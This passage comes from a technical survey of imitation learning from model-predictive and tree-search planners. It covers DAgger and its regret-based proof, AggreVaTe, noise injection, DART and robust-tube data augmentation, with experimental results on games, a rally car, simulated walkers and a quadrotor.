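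$$\pi_n=\pi_{n-1}+\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\left(\hat\pi_n-\pi^\star\right).$$

After $n$ rounds the planner still chooses a share $(1-\alpha)^n$ of the actions. When training ends, the engineer removes the planner and scales up the other shares so that they sum to 1.

The guarantee for SMILe requires a very small $\alpha$, of order $1/T^2$, and on the order of $T^2\log T$ rounds. For $T=100$ steps, that is about 46,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors. A larger $\alpha$ requires fewer rounds, but the early policies then keep more influence over the final controller. With $\alpha=0.1$ and 20 rounds, the first policy, trained only on the planner's own runs, still chooses 11% of the actions. Ross and colleagues object that some policies in the mixture are worse than others and that the controller may be unstable as a result.

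### The DAgger algorithm

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, keeps a single policy and combines the data instead of the policies.

```
D ← empty dataset
π̂_1 ← any policy
for i = 1 to N:
    run rollouts in which, at each step,
        the planner acts with probability β_i
        and the policy π̂_i acts otherwise
    for every state s reached, add (s, π*(s)) to D
    train π̂_{i+1} on all of D
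return the policy π̂_i that does best in validation
```

The planner labels every state, including those where the policy acts. In the earlier example, the policy lets a car drift 30 centimetres from the centre of the lane, where it has no training examples. DAgger records the planner's steering angle there but applies the policy's, so the car drifts on to 50 and then 80 centimetres, and DAgger records the planner's angle at each position. Retraining then gives the policy examples of how to steer back from all three positions. The original recordings stay in the dataset so that the policy does not lose what it had learned about driving in the centre.

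The mixing weight $\beta_i$ sets how often the planner acts during data collection. Most users set $\beta_1=1$, so that the first round is ordinary behaviour cloning and the initial policy doesn't matter. The simplest schedule then sets $\beta_i=0$ in all later rounds. Another decays the weight as $\beta_i=p^{\,i-1}$ for some $p$ below 1. The usual reason for a gradual handover, given in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), is to make the early rollouts safer while the policy is still unreliable. The theory requires only that the average weight goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

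### Why one of the policies must do well

The proof treats training as a repeated game. In each round the learner commits to a policy, the policy determines which states appear, and those states determine how the learner is scored. Let $\ell(s,\pi)$ measure how far policy $\pi$ is from the planner in state $s$, and suppose for now that the planner never acts after the first round. The loss in round $i$ is

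$$\ell_i(\pi)=\mathbb E_{s\sim d_i}\left[\ell(s,\pi)\right],$$

where $d_i$ is the distribution of states that $\hat\pi_i$ reaches. Any policy can receive a score on these states, but $\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)$ is the one that matters, because it is the error of $\hat\pi_i$ on its own states.

Now compare the learner's sequence of policies with the best single policy, chosen after all the data are in. Its average loss over the rounds is

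$$\varepsilon_N=\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i(\pi).$$

The difference between the learner's average loss and $\varepsilon_N$ is the average regret, $\gamma_N$. The smallest number in a list is never above the average, so

$$\min_i\ \ell_i(\hat\pi_i)\ \le\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)\ =\ \varepsilon_N+\gamma_N .$$

Suppose 20 rounds of training produce 20 policies with an average error of 5%, each measured on the states that policy visits, and the best single policy has an error of 3% on the pooled data. The average regret is then 2 percentage points, and at least one of the 20 policies has an error of 5% or less on the states it visits.

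A learning method is no-regret if $\gamma_N$ goes to zero for every sequence of losses. DAgger retrains on all the data so far, a strategy known as follow-the-leader. With this strategy, $\gamma_N$ falls roughly as $1/N$ if the loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. Squared error is strongly convex for a suitably regularised linear policy. By the recoverability bound, the extra cost is at most $uT(\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N)$. After about $uT$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, the regret term $uT\gamma_N$ is at most a constant.

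Convexity matters because, without it, follow-the-leader can keep alternating between bad policies. Suppose the learner can choose only between always steering left and always steering right. The first policy takes the car to the left side of the lane, where the planner steers right, so retraining selects the second policy. That policy takes the car to the right side, and retraining selects the first again. Each policy is wrong in nearly every state it reaches, but either one is right on about half of the pooled data, so the regret stays near 50% no matter how many rounds are run. If the learner can instead choose any fixed steering angle and uses squared error, retraining returns the average of all the planner's answers so far, which changes less each round and settles near straight ahead.

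If the planner keeps acting during data collection, this adds another term because the states come from the mixture of planner and policy, not from the policy alone. The policy acts without interruption for a whole rollout with probability $(1-\beta_i)^T$, so the proof can treat the two state distributions as close only when $\beta_i$ is below about $1/T$. For a horizon of 100 steps, $\beta_i$ falls below this threshold in round 8 if it halves every round, and in round 45 if it falls by 10% per round.

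Real training also uses only a sample of rollouts, $m$ per round. If the largest possible loss is 1, the basic version of the proof requires about 60,000 rollouts in total to bring the sampling error below 1% with 95% confidence. Ross and colleagues note that a sharper analysis may reduce this from order $T^2$ to about $T\log T$. The published experiments succeeded with far fewer rollouts.

### What the proof leaves open

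The guarantee is useful only when $\varepsilon_N$ is small. In the example of the fixed steering angle, the regret disappears, but no fixed angle can keep a car in its lane when the wind pushes it, so $\varepsilon_N$ stays large and the bound is weak. To conclude that DAgger finds a policy with a small error $\varepsilon$, Ross and colleagues must assume that some policy in the class achieves this error on any distribution of states that may arise. *An Invitation to Imitation*, from the draft textbook *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, summarizes the result as two possible outcomes: either the pooled data become too hard to fit, or one of the policies does well.

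The first outcome is a real possibility for a small network. It may be able to copy the planner near the centre of the lane, but not both there and at the verge, and every round adds more states for it to fit. For example, in tests by Viano and colleagues, data aggregation got worse as the student network shrank.

The theorem also does not identify the good policy, which need not be the last one. The engineer can compare the policies in validation rollouts, or pick one at random at the start of each rollout, which has the same guarantee on average. According to the textbook, the last policy is often good enough in practice. Formal results, again according to the textbook, exist only for methods with known no-regret algorithms, such as linear predictors, kernel machines and Gaussian processes. These do not include deep networks, so the evidence that DAgger works with deep networks is experimental.

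*Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* proves that one variant of DAgger needs no more samples than behaviour cloning, even when mistakes are irreversible and $u$ is as large as $T$.

### The kart and Mario experiments

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, with a human teacher. The policy was a linear function of the colours in a 25-by-19-pixel version of the screen, and it set the steering five times a second. The track floats in space, and a kart that falls off starts again from the middle of the track. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images.

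Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps by the human driver, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed little about recovering from a mistake. The cloned policy fell off the track three or four times per lap, according to the textbook. The SMILe policy still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. The DAgger policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. A linear policy was enough to drive the whole track, so behaviour cloning failed because of its data, not its policy class.

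In the second test, Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planner with full access to the game's internal state, so it could simulate the exact consequences of future actions. The policy received only 27,152 yes-or-no features of the current and recent images, and used four linear classifiers to decide which of four buttons to press. Each of the 20 rounds added 5,000 labelled states. The score was the average distance Mario covered in randomly generated stages, each about 4,250 units long.

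Behaviour cloning stalled again. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the recordings had no examples of Mario standing right against one. The cloned policy often walked up to an obstacle and stayed there until time ran out. DAgger's policies also got stuck in the early rounds, but the planner then labelled those states with actions that would free Mario.

DAgger reached an average distance of 2,980 when the planner acted only in the first round, and 3,030 when the planner's weight halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that under the first schedule Mario got stuck in one place, so the data contained many copies of the same scene, while under the second an occasional action by the planner freed him and made the data more varied. However, the difference is less than 2%. With a weight of $0.9^{\,i-1}$, learning was clearly slower, and in round 20 the planner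 still chose 14% of the actions.

The experiment also gives some evidence for keeping the old data. SEARN, an older method, mixes each new policy into the previous ones with a weight the engineer sets. With a weight of 1, SEARN replaces the old policy with one trained on the latest states, which made it unstable in Mario. DAgger did better than SEARN at every weight tried.

In a third test, on handwriting, the policy read words one letter at a time, with its guess for the previous letter as an extra input. A classifier that ignored the previous letter identified 82% of letters correctly, behaviour cloning 83.6%, and DAgger 85.5%. Replacing the policy outright worked about as well as DAgger here. Only a small part of each input depended on the policy's earlier output, so there was less distribution shift to correct.

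### Copying tree search in Atari games

The planner in *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play* was a tree search that used the game's emulator as its model. For most games, it simulated 10,000 trajectories of up to 300 steps before each decision. Each decision took seconds, while the network that replaced the planner needed about a ten-thousandth of a second. Recording 800 complete plays of each game took a few days of computing.

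The researchers collected the 800 games in two ways. For behaviour cloning, the planner played all of them. In the interleaved version, the planner played 200, a network learned from these, and the network then played the next 200 while the planner labelled every state it reached. Two more cycles brought the total to 800. This procedure is DAgger with $\beta_1=1$ and no planner actions after the first 200 games, except that the network chose a random action 5% of the time while collecting data. The table gives average scores, with all players choosing 5% of their actions at random.

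| Game | Planner | Behaviour cloning | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 7,233 | 5,342 | 5,388 |
| Breakout | 406 | 175 | 215 |
| Enduro | 788 | 558 | 601 |
| Pong | 21 | 19 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 18,850 | 11,574 | 13,189 |
| Seaquest | 3,257 | 2,273 | 2,701 |
| Space Invaders | 2,354 | 672 | 670 |

Interleaving raised the score by between 8% and 23% in four games and made almost no difference in the other three. Doubling the number of Enduro games to 1,600 raised the score of behaviour cloning from 558 to 581 and that of the interleaved version from 601 to 670, so the additional queries helped more in states that the network had reached.

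Most of the gap between the network and the planner remained in Breakout and Space Invaders. One possible reason is that the planner read the emulator's memory, while the network received only the last four frames as small greyscale images. Labelling the states that the network visits does not add the missing information to its input.

The networks also copied a flaw in the planner. In Seaquest, a submarine earns a large reward for bringing six divers to the surface, but collecting them can take longer than the 300 steps the planner looks ahead. The planner therefore did not try to save divers, and neither did the networks, however they were trained. DAgger can correct a policy's departures from the planner, but not the planner's own mistakes, because the planner supplies the labels.

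### A rally car that copies its planner

*Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) compared the two kinds of training on a real one-fifth-scale car weighing 22 kilograms. The planner was an MPC controller that planned two seconds ahead and used satellite positioning and motion sensors costing more than $6,000. The policy, a network of about 10 million parameters, set the steering and throttle 50 times a second using a camera and wheel-speed sensors that together cost less than $500.

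The paper also adapts the theory to continuous actions, for which counting mistakes makes little sense. Let $C^\star$ be the most that the planner's total remaining cost can change per unit of change in one action. Then

$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^\star)\le C^\star\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E\,\lVert\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^\star(s_t)\rVert,$$

where the states $s_t$ are those that the policy reaches. The constant $C^\star$ plays the part of recoverability, and it is small if the planner copes well with a disturbed action. A similar bound holds for behaviour cloning, with the sum taken over the planner's states, but its constant measures how well the unfinished policy copes with a disturbed action. In the worst case that constant grows with the number of steps left, which brings back the quadratic growth.

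The test was a one-minute drive (3,000 steps) around an oval dirt track about three metres wide. DAgger started from a policy cloned from 3,000 samples and added one rollout per round. The planner chose 60% of the actions in the first round, 36% in the second and 21% in the third. Pan and colleagues gave behaviour cloning the same amounts of data, all from the planner's driving. The last column shows how much the policy's actions differed from the planner's on the policy's own test drives.

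| Controller | Training samples | Share of the minute completed | Average speed | Imitation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | – | 100% | 6.05 m/s | 0 |
| Behaviour cloning | 3,000 | 100% | 4.97 m/s | 0.108 |
| Behaviour cloning | 6,000 | 51% | 6.02 m/s | 0.108 |
| Behaviour cloning | 9,000 | 53% | 5.79 m/s | 0.123 |
| Behaviour cloning | 12,000 | 69% | 5.95 m/s | 0.105 |
| DAgger, 1 round | 6,000 | 100% | 6.02 m/s | 0.090 |
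| DAgger, 2 rounds | 9,000 | 100% | 5.89 m/s | 0.075 |
| DAgger, 3 rounds | 12,000 | 100% | 6.07 m/s | 0.064 |

The policy cloned from the least data stayed on the track because it drove slowly. With more data, behaviour cloning learned to use the throttle as the planner did, and the faster car crashed in places that the planner's recordings hardly covered. One extra minute of mixed driving was enough to prevent this. Each row averages only three test drives, so the exact percentages for behaviour cloning are uncertain. However, the loss on the policy's own states fell steadily under DAgger but not under behaviour cloning.

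The data came from states fairly close to those the planner visits. When the planner takes 60% of the actions at random moments, the policy has about a one-in-10,000 chance of acting for the next ten steps, or a fifth of a second, without interruption. By the third round the chance is 9%. Mixing in the planner's actions this often protected the car, but it is far from meeting the proof's condition $\beta_i<1/T$, so the good result is better evidence of the method's practical value than of the theorem.

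### Forward training for linear MPC

For a linear system with a quadratic cost, Ahn and colleagues avoided the main drawback of forward training. Once the planner has brought the system close enough to its target, the limits on states and actions no longer affect the solution. The best action is then a fixed matrix times the state, a rule called the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which engineers can compute directly. Forward training therefore only has to cover the steps before the system enters this region. After training the policy for each step, the method runs a batch of test rollouts. If they all end inside the region, it stops training and uses LQR from then on.

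They also change the teacher to a robust version of MPC, because an imperfect policy behaves like the planner with a small disturbance added to each action. The robust planner uses slightly tighter limits, so that disturbances up to a chosen size $\varepsilon$ do not violate the real ones. With enough data, the learned controller satisfies all the real limits with high probability, and its extra cost is at most of order $\tau\varepsilon$, where $\tau$ is the number of steps the robust planner needs to reach the LQR region. The number of training runs grows with $\tau$ but only logarithmically with the horizon. The proof assumes that the policy class contains the planner, which is true for linear MPC if the network is large enough.

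In the simulations, each state variable would grow by 10% per step on its own, and the controller could push directly on only one of them. The planner looked 20 steps ahead, and each rollout lasted 30 steps. With three state variables and 900 demonstrations, behaviour cloning's average control objective (lower is better) was more than 40 times the planner's, while forward training's stayed below 1.2 times the planner's in every setting. With five variables, behaviour cloning's was more than 240 times the planner's with 900 demonstrations, and forward training's was less than 1.13 times with 450.

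Switching to LQR after 12 steps greatly reduced the data needed in the five-variable system. With 180 demonstrations, the cost was about 1.03 times the planner's, whereas ordinary forward training with 210 still had a cost about 35 times the planner's. On several systems with two state variables, however, Ahn and colleagues saw little difference between forward training and behaviour cloning. With only two dimensions, the planner's own runs may already cover the states that matter.

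### AggreVaTe: recording the cost instead of the action

DAgger counts every disagreement with the planner equally, so it can select a policy that performs much worse than another available one. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of a road beside a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, no action helps and the planner keeps the wheel straight, which is very easy to copy. Over 100 steps, a policy that drives off the cliff at once may disagree with the planner only once, while one that stays on the road and makes five harmless steering errors disagrees five times. If the policy class contains no perfect copy of the planner, DAgger may select the policy that drives off the cliff.

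Their method, AggreVaTe (from "aggregate values to imitate"), records what an action costs. Each training example takes one rollout:

1. Pick a time step $t$ at random and let the current policy act until then.
2. Take some exploratory action $a$ in the state $s$ that the policy has reached.
3. Hand over to the planner until the end of the rollout.
4. Record $s$, $t$, $a$ and the total cost from step $t$ onwards.

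This total estimates $Q^\star_t(s,a)$, the term that appears in the recoverability bound. The method adds the new examples to all the earlier ones and trains the next policy to choose actions with low recorded cost. Driving over the edge now has a very high cost because the planner cannot undo it, while a small steering error has a cost near zero.

The guarantee has the same form as DAgger's, $J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^\star)+T(\varepsilon_{\text{class}}+\varepsilon_{\text{regret}})$, plus a term that vanishes as the number of rounds grows. The factor $u$ is gone because $\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$ already measures errors by their cost. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) compares the best policy in the class with the planner and notes that $\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$ can then be negative. If the recorded costs show that some action is better than the planner's choice,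 the policy can learn it and outperform the planner. But the costs only show the benefit of changing one action before the planner resumes control. In Seaquest, a single move towards a diver would usually show no benefit, because the planner would immediately go back to ignoring divers.

Estimating an action's value by rollout takes many planner queries. With a horizon of 100, the planner has to choose about 50 actions on average to finish a rollout, which produces one example for one action, whereas DAgger gets an example from every query. An MPC planner can provide an estimate with far less computation because its solver already computes a predicted cost, as in the Q-loss of Ghezzi and colleagues. A tree search estimates the value of every available action in one query.

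Learning from values isn't always better, however. A simple way to train AggreVaTe is to predict the cost of each action by least squares and choose the action with the lowest prediction. The Atari researchers had tried a similar method on the planner's own states, training a network to predict the tree search's action values. In four of the seven games, it scored lower than the network that copied the planner's choices, including 2,405 against 5,342 in Beam Rider. It scored slightly higher in two. Ross and Bagnell's guarantee for this kind of training depends on the square root of the prediction error, so halving the extra cost may require cutting the error to a quarter.

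AggreVaTe can also fail because it assumes that the planner will take over. Suppose a short road to the goal runs along a narrow ridge and a longer one is safe. The planner can drive the ridge, but no policy in the class can. The ridge has the lower recorded cost because the planner does the rest of the driving when costs are measured. The policy therefore learns to take the short road and eventually falls off, although it could have learned to follow the long one. Costs measured with the current policy in control would include these falls. SEARN measures them this way in principle, but Ross and Bagnell consider the extra rollouts impractical for imitation learning.

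### When the policy reaches states where the planner cannot help

All these methods let an unfinished policy choose some of the states, and the first few policies often choose badly. In simulation, this mostly wastes computation. Labelling a useless state takes as much computation as labelling a useful one, and the label stays in the dataset, where fitting it uses part of a small network's capacity in every later round. Mario's many identical scenes are a mild example. The total can become large. De Baecke and colleagues used 1,441 rounds and about 1.19 million labelled states for a time-optimal MPC planner. Some variants therefore keep only part of the data. *Robust Neural Policy Distillation of Long-Horizon FCS-MPC for Flying-Capacitor Three-Level Boost Converters* (2026), which concerns a controller for power electronics, stores only the states where the policy and the planner choose different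 actions.

On real hardware, a bad early policy can break the machine. Pan and colleagues watched the car and stopped it by remote control when it was about to crash. They excluded the stopped rollouts from the training set, so it lacked the approach to each near-crash, where the policy most needed correction. *Safe Learning of Locomotion Skills from MPC* (2024) describes SafeDAgger, which hands control to the planner in unsafe situations. If the planner takes over early enough, the data include the recovery but not the states the policy would have reached without the intervention.

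An MPC planner may also find no solution. If a car is inside the track but heading for the wall too fast to turn away, every sequence of actions breaks a limit. Leaving such states out of the data is simple, but the policy then has no guidance in them. Ahn and colleagues instead query the planner at the nearest permitted state. This gives a sensible label if a car is slightly outside its lane, since the planner steers back from the edge. It works less well for a car going at 35 metres per second when the limit is 30. At exactly 30 the planner may hold its speed, so the policy gets no label for braking. The nearest permitted state may also lead unavoidably to a violation a few steps later, in which case the planner has no solution there either.

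## Disturbing and enlarging the planner's own data

Data aggregation collects recovery data by letting a partly trained policy take control. The planner can produce similar data while staying in control if random disturbances keep pushing it off its usual path. An engineer can also add states near that path to the recordings afterwards.

### ALVINN's shifted road images

ALVINN, an early neural network that steered a van, learned from a human driver who kept to the middle of the road and so never showed it how to return there. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau created the missing examples in software by turning each camera image into 14 more. The program shifted the view by up to 1.25 metres to either side and rotated it by up to 6 degrees, as if the van were somewhere else on the road.

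The program also had to correct the steering label. It assumed the driver was heading for a point a fixed distance ahead and calculated the direction that would take the displaced van to the same point. For example, if the point is 10 metres straight ahead and the shifted image places the van one metre too far to the right, the new label is about 6 degrees to the left.

After about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive at the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour. An earlier version had learned from 1,200 artificial road scenes, which took six hours to generate. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a variant that shifts the image only sideways, seven times in each direction in steps of 25 centimetres.

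This method needs the camera's position and a rule for correcting the label, but no further labels from the driver. The rule is easy to guess for a van on an empty road, but much harder for a robot with several joints and strict limits. An engineer who has a planner can instead query it in each displaced state, at one query per added state. The engineer still has to decide which displaced states matter.

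### Noise injection

With noise injection, the system's own dynamics determine which states enter the data. Each step of a recording works as follows:

1. The planner computes its action $a^\star(s)$ for the current state $s$.
2. The system carries out $a^\star(s)+\sigma z$, where $z$ is a random vector and $\sigma$ sets the noise level.
3. The engineer records $s$ with the clean action $a^\star(s)$ as its label.
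4. The planner continues from the state that results.

If the noise turns a car's wheel to the right, the car moves a few centimetres off centre, and the planner's next actions show how to steer back. A rollout of $T$ steps takes $T$ planner queries, the same as without noise.

In the unstable system $s_{t+1}=1.2s_t+a_t$, the copy that diverged had a smaller training error than the harmless copy with a constant offset. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to every action of the planner, the recorded states keep a typical size of 0.12 instead of shrinking to almost nothing. The noise raises the diverging copy's error over 100 steps from 0.00004 to about 0.4 and leaves the other copy's at 0.01, so training now selects the safe copy.

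Using the clean action as the label matters in practice. In their work on action chunks, Zhang and colleagues also trained policies for HalfCheetah, a simulated running figure, on strongly disturbed rollouts. Policies that learned the disturbed actions failed badly, while policies that learned the clean actions from equally noisy rollouts improved.

Noise injection can cause problems when the policy predicts chunks of actions. A recorded chunk contains the teacher's reactions to disturbances that came after the first state, which the policy cannot predict. Zhang and colleagues warn that this makes the targets look random when chunks are long. If the teacher is a planner, the target can instead be the plan it computes at each state, which contains no reactions to later noise.

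### How DART sets the noise

The noise should resemble the mistakes that the finished policy will make. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, derive a way to fit it. Let $L_{\text{rec}}$ be the policy's total error over a noisy recording and $L_{\text{own}}$ its total error over its own rollout, with the error at each step scaled to at most 1. Then

$$\left|L_{\text{own}}-L_{\text{rec}}\right|\le T\sqrt{\tfrac12\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p_{\hat\pi}\,\Vert\,p_{\pi^\star,\Sigma}\right)} .$$

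The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the policy's rollouts differ from those of the planner with noise of covariance $\Sigma$. Without noise it is infinite if the policy's continuous actions differ at all from the planner's, because a deterministic planner would never take them. Gaussian noise gives every action some probability and makes the divergence finite. The best fit is the average square of the policy's error,

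$$\hat\Sigma=\frac1T\,\mathbb E\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^\star(s_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^\star(s_t)\big)^{\!\top},$$

so a policy that errs more in steering than in throttle leads to more noise in steering.

Ideally, the average would be over the states the final policy reaches, but that policy does not exist until the data are complete, so DART works in rounds. In each round, it records rollouts with the current noise, trains a policy, measures the policy's errors on held-out recordings and updates the noise. It also rescales $\hat\Sigma$ so that the expected squared noise over a rollout adds up to $\alpha$, a guess at the final policy's total error on its own states. For example, if the error variance is 0.04 in steering and 0.01 in throttle, the expected squared noise adds up to 5 over 100 steps. If the engineer expects the final policy to have a total error of 15, DART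 triples both variances.

Another reason to scale the noise up is that DART's noise is independent from step to step, whereas a policy often repeats the same mistake for many steps. If a planner removes 5% of a deviation per step, independent errors of typical size 0.01 produce a typical deviation of 0.03, but a constant error of 0.01 builds up to a deviation of 0.2.

Laskey and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated walking or running figures, with a neural network as the teacher. DART matched DAgger on all four, while behaviour cloning did worse on Walker and Humanoid. On Humanoid, a figure with 17 actions, DART needed a third of DAgger's computing time. During data collection, DART's noise lowered the teacher's reward by 5%, whereas the policies that DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the teacher.

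DART saved time by retraining less often, after every 25 rollouts rather than after every one as DAgger did. The teacher was fast. With a slow planner, most of the time would go on planner queries, and both methods need one for every labelled state.

### Too little noise and too much

Too little noise barely widens the range of states in the recordings, while too much sends the planner into states that the policy will never reach but must use training data and capacity to learn. Laskey and colleagues tested this by drawing noise covariances at random and scaling each to a chosen total variance. With a total of 0.5, the policies did as well as with DART, but much smaller or larger totals could make their errors drastically worse.

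In a test with human teachers, a robot had to push objects aside to reach a mustard bottle. It succeeded 49% of the time with behaviour cloning, 79% when DART scaled the fitted noise by three, and 72% when DART scaled it by six. The larger noise may have distracted the four people controlling the robot. Noise would not distract a planner, but it can still push the robot into states from which the planner has no solution.

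### Why fixed noise can be enough

DART adapts its noise to the policy, but Zhang and colleagues prove that fixed noise of equal strength in every action direction can also prevent exponential error growth. Their theorem assumes that the system is incrementally stable under the planner, though it may be unstable otherwise. It also assumes that the dynamics, the planner and the policy are smooth. Half the rollouts have noise and half do not. With $\hat s_t,\hat a_t$ for the policy's rollout and $s_t^\star,a_t^\star$ for the planner's, the guarantee is

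$$\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\left\{1,\ \lVert\hat s_t-s_t^\star\rVert^2+\lVert\hat a_t-a_t^\star\rVert^2\right\}\ \le\ \frac{c\,T}{\sigma^2}\,\varepsilon_{\text{mix}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{mix}}$ is the total squared training error on the mixed data. The constant $c$ depends on smoothness and stability but not on the horizon. The noise level has an upper limit that also depends on smoothness.

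The proof first shows that the policy only has to be accurate in a narrow band around the planner's path. Suppose the planner halves every deviation and the band extends 0.1 to each side. If the policy's action is within 0.05 of the planner's everywhere in the band, the next deviation is at most $0.05+0.05=0.1$, so the policy never leaves the band.

The noise then has to provide enough data in the band. A policy's mistakes affect the system only through its actions, and the injected noise enters in the same way. Close to the planner's path, a small deviation $\delta_t$ evolves approximately as

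$$\delta_{t+1}\approx(A_t+B_tK_t)\,\delta_t+B_t\,\sigma z_t,$$

where $A_t$ and $B_t$ describe how the next state responds to the state and the action, and $K_t$ describes how the planner's action responds to the state. If action errors can push the state far in some direction, the noise does so too, and the recordings contain many examples there. Directions that the noise barely reaches are ones in which policy errors also do little harm. Steering noise never lifts a car off the road, for instance, but a policy's steering errors can't do that either. Curvature in the dynamics pushes some of the error in other directions, but this part shrinks with the square of the deviation.

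None of this depends on the current policy, so the engineer can record all the data before training begins. In theory, then, avoiding exponential growth in error does not require repeated interaction. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much repeated interaction might still improve the result.

The dataset includes clean rollouts because noise can keep the planner away from the states it usually visits. Take the system $s_{t+1}=s_t+a_t$ with several state variables and a planner that moves straight to zero and stays there. If every noise vector has length $\sigma$, every noisy state after the first is at distance $\sigma$ from zero. A policy could match the planner on all of these states and still be wrong at zero, where the planner would spend nearly all its time without noise. One clean rollout is enough to reveal this error, but without clean data the engineer would have to keep the noise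 very small to limit it.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that MPC does not strictly satisfy the smoothness assumption, but they expect the result to extend to piecewise smooth functions. In linear MPC, the slope of the planner's action changes abruptly where a limit begins to bind. A planner that passes an obstacle on the left from one position and on the right from the next violates the assumption more severely, because the action itself jumps. The theorem is also of little use when the network is too small to fit the wider data, because $\varepsilon_{\text{mix}}$ then stays large.

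### The HalfCheetah and Humanoid comparisons

Zhang and colleagues tested fixed noise on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, using teachers trained by reinforcement learning and rollouts of 300 steps. With noise injection, they collected all the data in one round, while for DAgger and DART they split the same number of rollouts across five. On HalfCheetah, strong enough noise did much better than behaviour cloning and about as well as DAgger and DART. On Humanoid, fixed noise reliably improved the policy, while DAgger and DART could fall behind. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to poor early rollouts in DAgger and overly aggressive noise shaping in DART.

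The share of clean rollouts made little difference once there were enough noisy ones. This agrees with a sharper version of the theorem, which requires only that the noisy data make the policy accurate enough to stay near the path.

These results seem to contradict Laskey and colleagues, who found that uniform noise produced unsafe policies, but the size of the noise probably mattered more than its shape. Laskey and colleagues used a standard deviation of 1 in each action dimension. HalfCheetah has six, so the noise vector had a typical length of about 2.4, whereas Zhang and colleagues used lengths of up to 1. The total variance of 0.5 that worked well for Laskey and colleagues corresponds to a length of about 0.7, which is within Zhang and colleagues' range. The theorem can't be used to choose the noise size because its constants are unknown in practice, so the engineer still has to try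 several levels.

### Sampling from a robust tube

If the planner is a robust form of MPC, its own calculations show how far disturbances can push the system. Tagliabue, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration-Efficient Guided Policy Search via Imitation of Robust Tube MPC*, use this to add recovery data without disturbing the system at all. Their planner assumes linear dynamics, $s_{t+1}=As_t+Ba_t+w_t$, with a known bound on the disturbance $w_t$. At each step it computes a reference state $\bar s$ and a reference action $\bar a$, and applies

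$$a=\bar a+K(s-\bar s).$$

The fixed matrix $K$, called the ancillary controller, pulls the system back towards the reference. The tube is a region around the reference that the system cannot leave as long as the disturbances stay within their bound. The planner tightens its limits on states and actions so that the real limits hold throughout the tube.

In the one-variable system, let $K=-0.7$ and let the disturbance be at most 0.1. A deviation $e$ from the reference becomes $0.5e+w$, so the tube extends 0.2 to each side, since $0.5\times0.2+0.1=0.2$. If the planner computes $\bar s=1$ and $\bar a=-0.5$, the label at the upper edge, $s=1.2$, is $-0.5-0.7\times0.2=-0.64$, and the label at the lower edge, $s=0.8$, is $-0.36$. Each extra label takes one small multiplication instead of an optimisation. These labels are safe corrections, but they don't always match what the planner would compute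 from the same state, because solving again might produce a different reference.

Tagliabue and colleagues approximate the tube with a box and sample either its corners or the centres of its faces. Their quadrotor, a small drone with four propellers, has eight state variables, so each recorded state gives 256 extra samples from the corners or 16 from the faces. A 70-step flight gives 1,120 extra samples from the faces.

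The policies learned to fly a seven-second figure of eight and were tested in simulated wind with a force of up to about 30% of the drone's weight. Some of the comparison methods used domain randomisation, which means training with random disturbances. When the planner is in control, domain randomisation closely resembles noise injection.

| Training method | Runs within all limits, wind | Difference from planner's actions, wind | Flights needed for full success, wind | Flights needed for full success, wrong drag |
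|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | under 1% | 24.15% | never | 6 |
| DAgger | 98% | 15.79% | 7 | 6 |
| Cloning, random disturbances | 95% | 10.04% | 14 | 9 |
| DAgger, random disturbances | 100% | 4.09% | 10 | 6 |
| Cloning, tube corners | 100% | 25.64% | 1 | 1 |
| Cloning, tube faces | 100% | 4.23% | 1 | 1 |
| DAgger, tube faces | 100% | 3.75% | 1 | 1 |

The first two result columns show performance after 20 to 30 flights, and the last two show when each method first reached full success. The corners gave a less accurate copy than the faces, perhaps because the network, with two layers of 32 units, was too small for so much extra data.

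A policy trained on one simulated flight without wind then controlled a real drone. The drone hovered in the wind of a leaf blower and flew the figure of eight at up to 3 metres per second past three leaf blowers. The wind pushed it well off its path but did not destabilise it. The policy needed more recordings to follow circles, figures of eight and sudden changes of position that it had not seen in training, but fewer than half as many as the comparison methods. The version of this policy tested on hardware was trained on ten flights.

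The policy needed 0.25 milliseconds per action on a laptop, compared with 55.3 for the planner. At the planner's speed, the seven flights that DAgger required take only about 27 seconds of optimisation, so using fewer flights saves little time in simulation. The saving would matter more if the planner took seconds per action, or if every recording required flying a real drone.

The policy is guaranteed to keep the system in the tube only if its errors and the wind together stay within the disturbance bound. In the one-variable example, if the wind takes up 0.08 of the allowed 0.1, the policy's action error must stay below 0.02. A larger bound allows more error, but it also widens the tube and tightens the planner's limits, which may leave the planner without a solution.

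### Policy-Calibrated DAgger

*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, September 2026) fits the noise without making the teacher act under it, but it still runs the policy. In each round, the teacher takes over when the policy is about to fail, and the method adds disturbed copies of these interventions to the training data. In the tests, the teacher was a motion planner that searches for a path by growing a random tree, and the policy was a diffusion model that predicts action chunks.

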